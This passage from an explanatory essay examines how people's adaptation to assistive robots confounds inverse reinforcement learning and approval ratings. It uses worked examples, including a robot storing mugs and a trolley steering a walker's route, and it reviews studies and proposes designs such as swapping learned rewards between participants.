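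The then-test remains popular, and more than half of the cancer studies reviewed in *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* used it. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients after knee-ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method separates a changed perspective from faulty recall. The study counted recalibration as meaningful only if it reached a tenth of the scale, which filters out small recall errors but not large ones.

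For robot studies, the think-aloud interviews may be more useful than the then-test. If Ana explains her rating on the first evening and again in the fifth week, a researcher can compare what she was judging each time without relying on her memory. If she talks about shelves the first time and broken plates the second, the two ratings measure different things.

### Contentment with what is available

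Ana's robot never offers her the high shelf, so she may have stopped wanting it because she can't have it. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good social choice if people adjust their wants to their possibilities. He uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian would say that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion does little to justify keeping them from him.

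Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and his argument applies to approval. If Ana is content with the low shelf because the robot always uses it, her contentment can't show that the robot was right to use it.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with adaptive preferences. Elster doesn't object when people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances, which he calls character planning. He objects to changes like that of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour, which happen without the person noticing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that being unconscious can't be the whole problem, because few people consciously cultivate a desire for food or sleep. He blames covert influence, where a preference has an explanation the person can't be aware of, so they haven't decided on that preference for themselves.

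*Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011) argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* also argues that many preferences philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who moves to a small flat and comes to prefer owning few things may be better off for it, even if they never thought about the change.

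Colburn's account suggests a check. A researcher could tell Ana that she may like the low shelf only because she got used to it during her five weeks with the robot. If she still wants her mugs there, her preference doesn't depend on not knowing where it came from. The check isn't perfect, since people may be reluctant to admit that a machine has influenced them.

Another approach is to consider how the preference affects the person. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns writes that, for Serene Khader, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in better conditions. Ana's preference about her mugs clearly doesn't meet this definition. But suppose a care robot fetches everything for an older man until he stops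 walking to the kitchen and says he prefers to stay in his chair. If sitting all day damages his health, his approval of the robot might meet it.

### The risk of dismissing what people say

People could easily use this idea to ignore anyone whose contentment surprises them. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon discusses evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this hard to believe. Disabled people know much more about what their lives are like, but others could dismiss their ratings as adaptation to a bad situation. Begon cites Elizabeth Barnes's warning that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences can entrench prejudice. Overriding what people say they want, supposedly for their own good, is also paternalistic.

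Robeyns describes three mistakes that Khader thinks outsiders make, all of which could occur in a study of household robots. Outsiders may blame a person's psychology when the problem is a lack of options. Ana, for example, may keep using the robot because she can't afford another. Outsiders may also overlook a trade-off, such as Ana accepting the wrong shelf in return for a free evening. Or they may fail to recognise a good life that differs from their own, since the man in the chair may be saving his strength for his grandchildren.

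Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real but quotes David Clark's judgement that the available evidence gives "only limited support" to the claim that they are widespread. She describes Khader's remedy as a conversation in which someone who suspects that a person has an adaptive preference first tries to understand how it affects that person's life, then looks for a way forward with them.

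Begon is more precise about when to trust people, arguing that the same person can be reliable on one question but not on another. People's choices and satisfaction may mislead us even when their answers about what they would prefer in other circumstances don't. Ana may be completely reliable about whether she is happy with her kitchen, but we can learn little from her happiness about whether the robot understood her demonstration. If we ask her where she would want the mugs with a better robot, we can learn about her preferences without treating her as someone who doesn't know her own mind.

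### Do robots change what people value?

Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that robots that learn people's preferences are also likely to change them. They claim that a robot that adapts to a person changes what that person does, and they cite behavioural research suggesting that actions can create preferences as well as reveal them. A person may do something for a reason other than liking it and come to like it afterwards. If so, a robot that changes behaviour can change preferences, and it becomes manipulative if it has a stake in how people behave.

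They think this risk is greater for robots than for recommender systems or smart interfaces, because a robot is physically present and people respond to it socially. They cite studies in which people followed healthcare instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, changed their answers to match those of a group of robots, and empathised more with a physical robot than with a virtual one.

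The article makes a short argument and reports no experiment of its own. It mainly describes evidence about compliance, conformity and people's reactions to robots. Someone can follow a robot's instructions, or change an answer to match a group, without coming to value anything new. The evidence that behaviour can change preferences comes from research on people in general, and Franklin and Ashton don't measure how strong this effect is when a robot causes the behaviour.

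They also overstate the conclusion. Early on they say that behaviour *can* lead to new preferences, but by the end that any change in behaviour caused by a robot "results in the formation of new preferences." The drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study are a counterexample. They learned to pass an autonomous car instead of yielding to it, but did so to earn points, which they had wanted from the start. The weaker claim is plausible and is enough to make a researcher cautious about Ana. If she reaches for the low shelf every morning because her mugs are there, she may well come to like it.

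### Earlier or later preferences?

If Ana's preference has changed, a researcher has to decide which version to compare with the learned reward. The later one is usually better informed. By the fifth week, she knows how the arm moves and what it is like to find her mugs by the sink. Her opinion on the first evening was partly a forecast, and people often forecast this kind of thing badly. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* notes that people who imagine having an illness or disability generally expect a lower quality of life than patients report. Earlier research suggests that they focus on the drawbacks and don't foresee how they would adapt, although a change in how people use the rating scale can be mistaken for adaptation.

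The earlier preference has the advantage that the robot influenced it less. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* describes the same difficulty in economics, where an economic system can shape the preferences people use to judge it. The paper compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

Later approval may not show that one robot is better than another. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, examine the idea that a choice is good for people if they judge themselves to be better off. They argue that this test may give no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Similarly, if five weeks with either shelf would bring Ana's rating to six, her approval would support whichever robot she happened to get.

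It is also possible that neither of her two preferences is a mistake. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for them from another.

Ana's present wish should normally count for more than her earlier one when the robot decides where to put the mugs tonight, because it is her kitchen and little is at stake if she is wrong. But if a researcher is judging whether the robot inferred her wishes correctly, the earlier preference matters more, because that is what her demonstration was evidence about.

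However, the earlier preference may need correcting for factual mistakes. The woman in the table example said she wanted the robot to face away, but she most wanted to avoid hitting the door frame. A robot that turned to face the door would have gone against her stated choice but still served her original aims.

Later approval deserves more trust when the person has tried the alternatives, could have refused the robot's way, and can say what changed their mind. The earlier preference deserves more trust when the person already knew the options well and the robot then took one away. Ana had kept her mugs on the high shelf long before the robot arrived, and the robot has never put them there, so her complaint on the first evening is better evidence about where the mugs should go than her contentment in the fifth week. But she had never used a robot arm before, so if she has changed her mind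 about how fast it should move, her later opinion is the better guide.

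## What happens to reward learning when the person adapts during it?

Ana's robot learned where to put the mugs from demonstrations she gave before she got used to it. Other robots keep learning from what people do while they work together. This may help fix early mistakes, but by then people are responding to the robot. They may go along with it to avoid trouble, they may still be learning, and their choices may depend on what they expect it to do next. Standard IRL treats behaviour as the product of one fixed reward and a known decision rule, so any other influence on a person's choices distorts the estimate of what they want.

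### Two routes home

Suppose a man walks home from the shops every day with a robot trolley. He values route A one unit more than route B, but he doesn't always take the better route. He follows a logistic rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

On his own, he picks A on 73% of days. If the trolley heads for B, he can still take A, but he has to stop and haul the trolley round, which lowers A's value to him by 1.5 units. A is then worth half a unit less to him than B, so he picks it on only 38% of days.

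A robot that uses standard IRL infers the man's reward from his choices. The natural logarithm of 0.38/0.62 is about −0.5, so the robot infers that B is better by half a unit, although the man still prefers A by one unit.

Collecting more data makes this worse. Suppose the trolley heads for B for 100 days and the man takes B on 62 of them. Under the standard model, that record is about 500 billion times more probable if B is better by half a unit than if A is better by one unit, so the robot becomes almost certain, wrongly, that B is better.

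The robot also acts on its estimate, and its actions produce more evidence for that estimate. Suppose the trolley follows the man for three days and then heads for whichever route he has taken more often. There is about an 18% chance that he takes B at least twice in those three days. If he takes B exactly twice, and the trolley then heads for B for 100 days, the tally will be about 64 days on B and 39 on A. If the trolley had kept following him instead, the unlucky start would hardly have mattered, and the tally would have been about 74 days on A and 29 on B.

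If the trolley heads for A instead, the man takes A on 92% of days and the robot infers that A is better by 2.5 units. He does prefer A, but only slightly, so the robot overestimates his preference and the trolley might take him on a long detour to reach A. Two people with the same preference could therefore end up with estimates of 2.5 and −0.5 because of what they happened to do in the first three days.

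### When the robot knows the cost

If the robot's model includes the 1.5 units that the man loses by opposing it, the robot can add 1.5 to its estimate of −0.5 and get the true value of 1. Even a rough figure helps, because any assumed loss above 0.5 units gives the estimate the correct sign.

However, the robot can't work out from these choices alone how much the man loses by opposing the trolley. He would also choose A 38% of the time if he liked both routes equally and lost half a unit by opposing the trolley, or if he preferred B by half a unit and lost nothing by opposing it. The robot needs other evidence, such as his choices when the trolley isn't with him.

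The penalty he expects for opposing the trolley can also depend on whether he thinks it will give way. If he thinks there is an even chance that it will give way at once, the expected penalty is 0.75 units and he picks A on 56% of days. As he learns that it never gives way, that share falls to 38%, although neither what he wants nor what the robot does has changed. Under the adaptability model, this would count as him becoming more willing to switch.

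A correction can also introduce errors. Suppose the man finds a good bakery on route B and comes to prefer that route by half a unit, and he can turn the trolley easily. A robot that still adds 1.5 units will wrongly conclude that he prefers A. A robot that attributes all agreement to reluctance will be slow to detect genuine agreement.

### Learning by swapping roles

One way to reduce the problem is to learn from the person when the robot isn't leading. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) had people and a robot swap jobs, as human teams sometimes do in training. The cross-training robot in the table-carrying experiment used this method.

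The task was to place three screws and drill them. In the forward phase, the person placed the screws and the robot drilled, and the robot updated its estimate of what the person would do next. In the rotation phase, the person did the drilling. Whenever the person took an action *a* in a situation *s*, the robot raised its reward for that action by a constant:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

This is much cruder than IRL, which Nikolaidis and Shah mention as an alternative. But its advantage is that the person shows the robot how to do the robot's own job without having to work around the robot's drilling.

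Thirty-six people from MIT each described their preferred way of doing the task, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a different way. One group then cross-trained with the robot in a virtual environment. The other group always placed the screws and marked each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, everyone did the task with a real robot called Abbie.

People who cross-trained agreed more strongly than the other group that "Abbie perceives accurately what my preferences are" (4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.76). The robot's plan also matched 96% of the drilling actions they wanted, compared with 75% in the other group.

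After the training, though, Nikolaidis and Shah asked people which drilling actions they wanted and told them to answer based on their training with the robot. A match could therefore mean that the robot had learned the person's preference or that the person had adopted the robot's. Eight of the 36 people changed their preference. The paper doesn't report which way they changed, but since the robot began by doing something they hadn't asked for, some may have come to prefer what it did.

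For the 28 people who kept their preference, a match is good evidence that the robot learned, because it had started out doing something else. But the published figures of 96% and 75% combine these people with the rest. Another test, limited to the 28, found that the robot ended up less uncertain about their next actions after cross-training (p = 0.04). This shows that their behaviour became more predictable to the robot, but not that the robot had learned their reward.

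In the cross-training group, the robot's uncertainty at the end differed significantly between people who had kept their preference and people who had changed it. The researchers suggest that this measure could be used to detect changes in the operator's behaviour, or mistakes. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) also discuss this idea in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*. A robot would still have to distinguish mistakes from changes in behaviour, because it should ignore a mistake but may need to follow a new preference.

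### Helping people who are still finding out what they like

Cross-training assumes that people can show the robot what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the paper by Lawrence Chan and colleagues discussed in the last section, instead models people who are still discovering their preferences. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot decides which one they get without seeing how well earlier ones turned out.

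If people already know which option is best and make only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whatever they ask for most often and make a limited number of errors. With someone who is still learning, the same robot can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose Ana knows what the high shelf is like but has never used the low one, which would suit her better. She tries the low shelf once, chips a mug and goes back to asking for the high one. The robot then keeps using the high shelf, so she never tries the low one again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when the person always asks for whatever has worked best so far.

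They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, where each success was worth one point. They used five learning strategies and measured how many points the robot's help added:

| How the simulated person chose | Robot knew how the person was learning | Robot assumed the person already knew what was best |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
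| Each option according to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-perfect strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the person's learning, its help was worse than no help for four of the five strategies. For three of the strategies, it also gave less weight to the true success rates after watching five choices than it had before seeing any.

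The people who were best at learning weren't the easiest to help. Someone who switches after every failure does badly alone, but the robot can infer exactly what happened from each switch. With the robot's help, this strategy did nearly as well as the best unassisted one. By the same reasoning, a person who puts up with a bad result is hard to help. If Ana stops moving her mugs back, the robot loses its main evidence that something is wrong.

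In one version, where the robot could either act or let the person choose, it learned to try the options itself first, which let the person find out what each one was like. It then watched what the person chose and settled on the option that seemed best. For Ana, the robot might keep her mugs on each shelf for a few evenings before drawing any conclusions.

The model assumes that each option has a fixed value, which the person discovers by trying it. If using the low shelf makes Ana fond of it, the robot is changing the value it is trying to measure. The robot also needs a model of how the person learns. With the first strategy in the table, its help raised the score only when that model was exactly right. All the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call research into how real people learn an important next step.

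A later paper, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), adds people who are averse to risk and makes the robot's job easier by letting it observe the rewards as well. A robot may be able to see whether a mug broke, but not how much Ana likes reaching for it.

### Learning from someone's improvement

A person's early mistakes can be informative if the person later corrects them. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine a French visitor watching a Japanese friend learn a board game. He can't ask her about the rules, but he may work out what the game rewards by watching her improve, and perhaps end up playing better than she does.

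Their method assumes that the learner has a fixed reward and gets better at pursuing it. It also assumes a particular kind of improvement, in which the learner works out how good each action is under their present behaviour and then chooses better actions more often. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of each action before and after one such improvement, this reward explains the change:

r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a | s) + τγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]

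τ sets how random the learner's choices are, and γ discounts later rewards. KL measures how far apart the old and new probabilities are, and E averages it over the situations that might come next. The resulting reward can differ from the true reward by terms like those h added in the first section, but it leads to the same best behaviour.

Jacq and colleagues tested this on artificial learners. In a small grid world where the observer knew π₁ and π₂ exactly, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible, while the learner had reached only 0.72. They also tested four simulated robots, where the observer had to estimate the learner's behaviour from samples. On three of them, an agent trained on the inferred reward improved 40% to 54% more than the learner had.

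On the fourth, a hopping robot, the trained agent ended up with a lower score than the learner had at the start. The researchers suspect that the learner fell so often early in training that the method assigned reward to lying on the ground. Something similar could happen in Ana's kitchen, where the mugs end up on the low shelf every evening whether she wants them there or not.

The method goes wrong when a person's behaviour changes without improving, as it did for the man with the trolley. He took route A on 73% of days before the trolley began to lead, and on 38% afterwards. For a single choice with no later consequences, γ is zero and the formula reduces to τ log π₂. With τ set to 1, it gives B an advantage of half a unit, the same error as before. The method treats his move to B as progress towards what he wants, but he switched only to avoid hauling the trolley.

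Later versions make other assumptions about how the learner changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer sees both the learner's behaviour and the internal parameters that produce it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) doesn't require the parameters, but assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps at a known rate. These assumptions are reasonable for software, but an observer can't look up the learning rate of a person like Ana.

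### How much can a robot recover?

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer could learn from a changing person even with unlimited data. It considers two kinds of learner.

The first is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward someone misses by not choosing the best option from the start, and for this learner the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do well at identifying the best option by guessing whatever the person chose last. But no method can guarantee recovering the rest of the reward. If someone always takes route A, they may love A and hate B, or not care which they take.

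The second kind of person keeps making logistic choices, like the man with the trolley, while their estimates of the rewards get closer to the truth. Because this person sometimes takes the worse option, the observer can also learn how much worse it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the relative rewards from how often the person has chosen each option so far, with an average error that shrinks over time. To do this, the observer must know how random the person's choices are.

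Suppose a man chooses at random for his first 20 walks, because he doesn't know the routes, and then takes A on 73% of the next 180. Over all 200 walks, he has taken A about 71% of the time, which implies that A is better by 0.89 units. The true figure is 1, and the estimate will keep getting closer to it as he walks more.

This works because the man's early confusion goes away. The penalty for opposing a trolley remains, so his choices come to reflect each route's value minus that penalty, and the estimate settles at −0.5. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires the person's own estimates to approach the true reward.

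It doesn't cover a real change of preference either. Like the methods of Chan and Jacq and their colleagues, it lets the person's knowledge change but keeps the true reward fixed. Suppose someone prefers route A by one unit for 100 days and then route B by one unit for 100 days. They will have taken each route about equally often, so the observer will conclude that they have no preference, even though they had one throughout.

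Giving recent choices more weight would help a robot keep up with a new preference. So would the cooking method described earlier, which is more selective and looks for the point at which a person's goal changed. But the robot has also had the most time to influence a person's recent choices. If Ana has stopped resisting, a robot that discards her old behaviour will discard its best evidence about the high shelf.

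### Carrying a preference to a new task

Some robots are meant to learn a preference in one task and use it in another, which makes sense only if the preference stays the same. The model-aeroplane study by Nemlekar and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, makes this assumption explicit by applying the reward weights from a short task unchanged to the aeroplane task.

The weights describe general habits, such as staying with the same part or tool and leaving hard work until the end. The short task had six steps and the aeroplane task had 17. People planned their preferred order for five minutes before each demonstration, and the researchers varied which task came first.

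Random weights predicted people's actions almost as well as the learned ones, probably because the aeroplane leaves people little choice. Some steps have to come before others, and few options remain by the end. The first step is a better test because there were always three possible actions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The transferred weights predicted it correctly for 11 of the 19 people, or 58%. This is evidence that some preferences carry over, though from a small group.

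Two failures show the limits of learning preferences from the short task. One person saved physically hard steps for last in both tasks. In the short task, the mentally hard steps also happened to come late, so the method wrongly learned that the person preferred to leave those until last too. Another person left the propeller hub until the end, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers. Nothing in the short task was similarly fragile, so the weights could not include this concern.

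No robot took part in the assembly, so the study doesn't test whether preferences stay stable when people have a robot to adapt to. The researchers planned to add a robot that performs the predicted actions, and noted that people's preferences might change during longer tasks.

In a related study, *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) predicted people's actions without learning a reward. They grouped 18 people by the order in which each person built an IKEA bookcase. The robot works out which group a new person resembles and brings the part that group would need next.

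If the person accepts the part, the method adds it to the record of what they have done and uses that record to predict their next step. Someone who had planned to start with the shelves might use a board because it is already in their hands. The robot could then place them in the group that likes to start with boards, and bring another board.

### Predicting people without knowing what they want

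The bookcase method shows that a robot can aim to predict behaviour without representing anyone's reward. Even when a robot does learn a reward, good predictions may not show that it is the right one. In the trolley example, a robot that ignores the cost of opposing it is wrong about the man's preference, but its predictions are perfect as long as the trolley keeps heading for B:

| How often the man takes route A | Trolley heads for B | Trolley follows him | Trolley heads for A |
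|---|---|---|---|
| What he does | 38% | 73% | 92% |
| Prediction that ignores the cost | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Prediction that includes the cost | 38% | 73% | 92% |

Researchers often test a model's predictions on data set aside before training. If all the data come from days when the trolley headed for B, this test can't tell the two models apart. The difference between them appears only when the robot behaves differently, which is why experimental controls matter.

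Passing the test in all three columns would still show only what the man wants at the time of the test. If he preferred A when the robot first watched him but came to prefer B after months of walking that way, an accurate model of his present choices would include only the preference for B. To recover the earlier preference, the robot would need evidence from before he adapted or a reliable account of how he had changed.

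Ana's robot puts the mugs on the low shelf, so it could easily learn to predict that she will reach for that shelf every morning, and it would be right almost every time.

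## Which study designs can separate a correct reward from human adaptation?

Ana has lived with only one robot, so a researcher can't tell from her rating of six how much of her approval comes from the reward it learned. To find out, the researcher needs some people to live for just as long with a robot that learned its reward from somebody else.

### Swapping rewards between people

Suppose 120 people each demonstrate how to put away the dishes, and a researcher uses IRL to learn a reward from each of them. The researcher then pairs people whose rewards make the robot do different things. Ana's partner is Carla, whose demonstrations taught the robot to use the high shelf. A coin toss decides whether they practise with their own rewards or each other's. Five weeks later, everyone watches the robot follow both rewards and rates each one. Nobody tells them where either reward came from.

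Here are some invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Rating of own reward | Rating of partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with own reward | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Practised with partner's reward | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The 1.2-point difference in the first row can't be attributed to learning from the individual alone, because the people in that row had also practised with the reward they rated higher. Those who had practised with their partner's reward rated it 0.4 points above their own.

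The fit effect compares people's own rewards with their partners', averaged over the two groups:

[(5.8 − 4.6) + (5.0 − 5.4)] / 2 = 0.4

The familiarity effect compares the reward people practised with and the one they didn't:

[(5.8 − 4.6) + (5.4 − 5.0)] / 2 = 0.8

In the first group, the two effects add up to the gap of 1.2. In the second, they work in opposite directions, and the effect of familiarity is larger.

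Pairing people also controls for rewards that are better for everyone. If Carla's reward leads to fewer broken mugs, Carla will rate her own reward higher and Ana will rate her partner's higher, so the advantage cancels out in the fit effect.

A fit effect of 0.4 is hard to detect in a small study. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with seven people in each group the standard error of the fit effect would be about 0.4, as large as the effect. The researcher would need about 110 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting it.

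Even a clear fit effect shows only that people prefer their own learned rewards to a stranger's, and a preferred reward can still be wrong about the wine glasses. A fit effect near zero could mean that the robot learned nothing specific to each person, or that everyone wants much the same thing.

The averages also don't show which reward Ana herself would prefer after equal practice. If she practised with her own reward and now gives both robots a six, the researcher could subtract the average familiarity effect and guess that she would prefer Carla's. But Ana may have got used to her robot more or less than most people did.

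### When practice helps one reward more

In the table, practice adds 0.8 points for both rewards. If it added more for one than for the other, fit and familiarity would interact.

Suppose the first group had rated their own reward 6.4 instead of 5.8. Practice would then add 1.4 points to people's ratings of their own rewards and 0.8 to their ratings of their partners'. Their own rewards would lead by 0.4 points without practice and by 1.0 with it. They may have needed practice to notice how well a reward suited them, much as people in Liu and colleagues' study came to favour the most useful robot.

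Practice might instead do more to raise ratings of a partner's reward, because people have more to get used to when the mugs are in the wrong place. The limits of the scale can produce the same pattern, since someone who starts at 6.5 can go up by only half a point.

The rating of 6.4 may also arise because living with a robot that suits them makes people more generous towards robots in general. A fit effect of 0.7, a familiarity effect of 1.1 and an extra 0.3 points of generosity in the first group would produce the same four averages. To check, the researcher could have everyone rate the same third robot, which nobody has practised with. If the first group rates that robot higher too, generosity is the more likely explanation.

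### The two rewards must lead to different behaviour

Ana and Ben would make a useless pair because their robots both learned to put mugs on the low shelf, so neither person would notice if they swapped rewards. Comparing the learned weights isn't enough to rule out such a pair, so the researcher has to run both rewards in the test kitchen and compare what the robot does.

The test should include the situations where the rewards lead to different behavior. Two rewards might lead to the same behavior with mugs but not with wine glasses, so people who only watch the robot handle mugs can't express a preference between the two rewards.

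Both rewards should also lead to competent work. If the partner's reward makes the robot leave plates on the floor, almost anyone will prefer their own. That preference would be weak evidence that the robot learned anything particular to them.

### Hiding whose reward it is

People may favour a robot because they believe it learned from them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students later rode as passengers and rated four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Depending on the driving task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had failed to identify their own style.

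People may have liked a style because they thought it was their own, or the causation may run the other way. If the first explanation is even partly right, telling Ana that a robot learned from her could raise her rating of the robot.

Hiding whose reward participants are judging takes some effort. After some participants in a pilot recognised their own driving from the effects of oversensitive steering and stiff brakes, Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls, smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and reordered the tasks. They also never used the phrase "driving style" in front of participants. A researcher can't hide how familiar the behaviour is, though. In a kitchen, Ana would recognise the robot she had practised with as soon as it reached for the low shelf.

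The driving results also show that people may rate their own reward below someone else's for reasons unrelated to practice. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) reports that most people in another simulator study preferred a passive style and gave their own driving mediocre ratings. A robot could therefore learn perfectly how someone drives, and that person could still prefer a reward learned from a more cautious driver.

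A brief search found no experiment that used another person's learned reward as a control. The search didn't include terms such as "yoked" or "swapped", so such experiments may well exist. The study by Basu and colleagues came closest because it included another participant's driving. But the cars replayed recordings instead of following learned rewards, and nobody practised with one style before rating the others. Basu and colleagues also don't report a separate rating for the other participant's style.

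### Ratings before practice

The familiarity effect includes only how much higher people rate a reward they have practised with than one they have not. If people also adjust to robot arms in general, as they seem to have adjusted to the exoskeleton in the gait-pattern study, both ratings rise and the difference between them stays the same.

Ratings from before practice would show this general adjustment. Suppose everyone initially rated their own reward 4.0 and their partner's 3.6. By the end, ratings in both groups have risen by 1.0 for the unpractised reward and 1.8 for the practised one. People have therefore adjusted more than the familiarity effect of 0.8 suggests.

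Participants who give early ratings may repeat them later to seem consistent, so it would help if some participants skipped the first round. Their rating standards may also change over the five weeks, and the then-test, which is meant to correct for this, relies on memory.

The robot must keep the same reward throughout practice. If it goes on learning, a higher rating could mean that the robot improved, that the person adjusted, or both. But complaints can't change a fixed reward, so people may put up with a mistake they would normally have corrected in the first week. The study would then overstate how much people adapt to a robot that keeps learning.

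### Fresh demonstrations

People may rate the robot more highly while still doing the task their own way. To check for this, the researcher can ask for new demonstrations after practice and see whether the old reward still explains them.

Suppose Carla practised with Ana's reward, so her mugs spent five weeks on the low shelf. The reward the robot learned from Carla at the start predicts that she will use the high shelf 80% of the time. She now demonstrates where to put 20 more mugs. The researcher learns a new reward from ten of these demonstrations, and it predicts the high shelf 30% of the time. In the other ten, Carla uses the high shelf three times. The new reward makes that result far more probable than the old one does:

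(0.3 / 0.8)³ × (0.7 / 0.2)⁷ ≈ 340

The researcher sets ten demonstrations aside because a reward nearly always fits the data it was learned from. Scoring Carla's original demonstrations under both rewards is also useful. If the new reward explains them as well as the old one does, the robot may have learned the wrong reward at first, and Carla may not have changed.

If Carla's rating has risen but she still puts most mugs on the high shelf, she has probably become more tolerant or started rating more generously. If she now uses the low shelf herself, her strategy or preference has changed.

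This check could go wrong with Ana, who used the low shelf at first because steering the arm higher was fiddly. After five weeks of practice, she may be able to steer it to the high shelf. A new reward would then seem to show a change in her preference, when only her skill had changed. It would be better to let her place the mugs by hand both times, with the kettle back where it was. Even then, she might use the low shelf out of habit.

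*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes a study that collected fresh behaviour in this way. Participants wrote traffic rules for a mobile robot, and later steered it themselves and could break their own rules. Researchers can therefore compare what people asked for with what they did. But each session lasted only about an hour, so people had little time to adapt.

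### Taking a break and changing the order

Researchers can also take the robots away and ask for ratings again two months later. Suppose people who practised with their own reward now rate it 5.5 and their partner's 4.8, while the other group rates their own 5.2 and their partner's 5.1. The fit effect is still 0.4, but the familiarity effect has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, so people who had come to prefer their partner's reward now slightly prefer their own.

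A break won't undo all adaptation, though. Most of the cadets who trained in an exosuit returned after five months with their energy savings largely intact. Ana might stay in practice by leaving her kettle by the sink and using the low shelf after the robot has gone. People who disliked their robot may also be less willing to come back, which would raise average approval among those who do.

Because the effects of practice can last, it is also risky to have each person practise with both rewards in turn. Researchers often counterbalance such studies by having half the participants start with one version and half with the other. This works if practice with either version has the same effect on the rating of the other. But suppose five weeks with the high-shelf robot teach people to steer well, which adds a point to their later rating of the low-shelf robot, while practice with the low-shelf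 robot adds nothing to their rating of the high-shelf one. Averaged over the two orders, the low-shelf robot gains half a point unrelated to its reward.

It is safer to let each person practise with only one reward and to counterbalance only the order of the final ratings. Each viewing then lasts minutes instead of weeks, so it has less time to affect the next.

### Preferred settings against altered ones

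In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) learned a reward from each of eight people and then tested whether they still chose the setting it favoured. Participants first walked for ten minutes with the same standard setting. They then made 12 choices between pairs of settings, walking for 20 seconds with each. The algorithm used these choices to learn weights for six features describing the strength and timing of the exoskeleton's push.

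After a rest, people compared their preferred setting with altered versions of it, and most kept choosing the original. But this check failed for four of the eight when the researchers changed how quickly the push built up. The changes were large, up to 7% of a stride for a feature that had varied by only 10% during learning. These four people may not have been able to feel the difference. If so, they couldn't have distinguished two rewards that differed only in that feature.

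The test shows that people will choose a learned setting again shortly after teaching it, but not that the setting suits them better than another participant's would. In all eight preferred settings, the backward push on the leg peaked close to the earliest time available, so swapping settings between participants would have changed that feature little. Adding a comparison with another participant's preferred setting would have taken less than a minute per person.

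The result also provides little evidence about adaptation, because people may have already tried their preferred setting during the 12 choices, while the altered versions were new to them. However, people didn't stay with the standard setting after using it for ten minutes. Its backward push peaked 15% of the way through the stride, while the peak in their final choices averaged about 11%.

### Predicting preferences from recorded answers

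The exoskeleton settings someone likes at one walking speed may help predict which settings they like at a similar speed. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tested this idea with nine adults. Six used an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, and six used an elbow exoskeleton under five combinations of load and prior exercise. Participants said whether each setting was acceptable and whether they preferred it to the previous one.

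The researchers used all of each person's answers to estimate how much that person liked every possible setting. They then checked how closely a method could match this estimate with only five trials in each condition. Sharing information between conditions raised the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow. It also improved predictions of answers the method hadn't been given.

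These results show that the method can make better use of limited answers. As Baek and colleagues point out, the estimates they tried to match came from a model, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean a better account of what people want. Nobody used a setting the method had chosen for them, so the study can't show whether people would endorse the result.

Baek and colleagues compared the methods on recordings partly because preferences may change with experience. Every method worked from the same history, so none could do better by changing people's preferences. This also meant the study could not measure how people respond once a machine starts acting on their answers.

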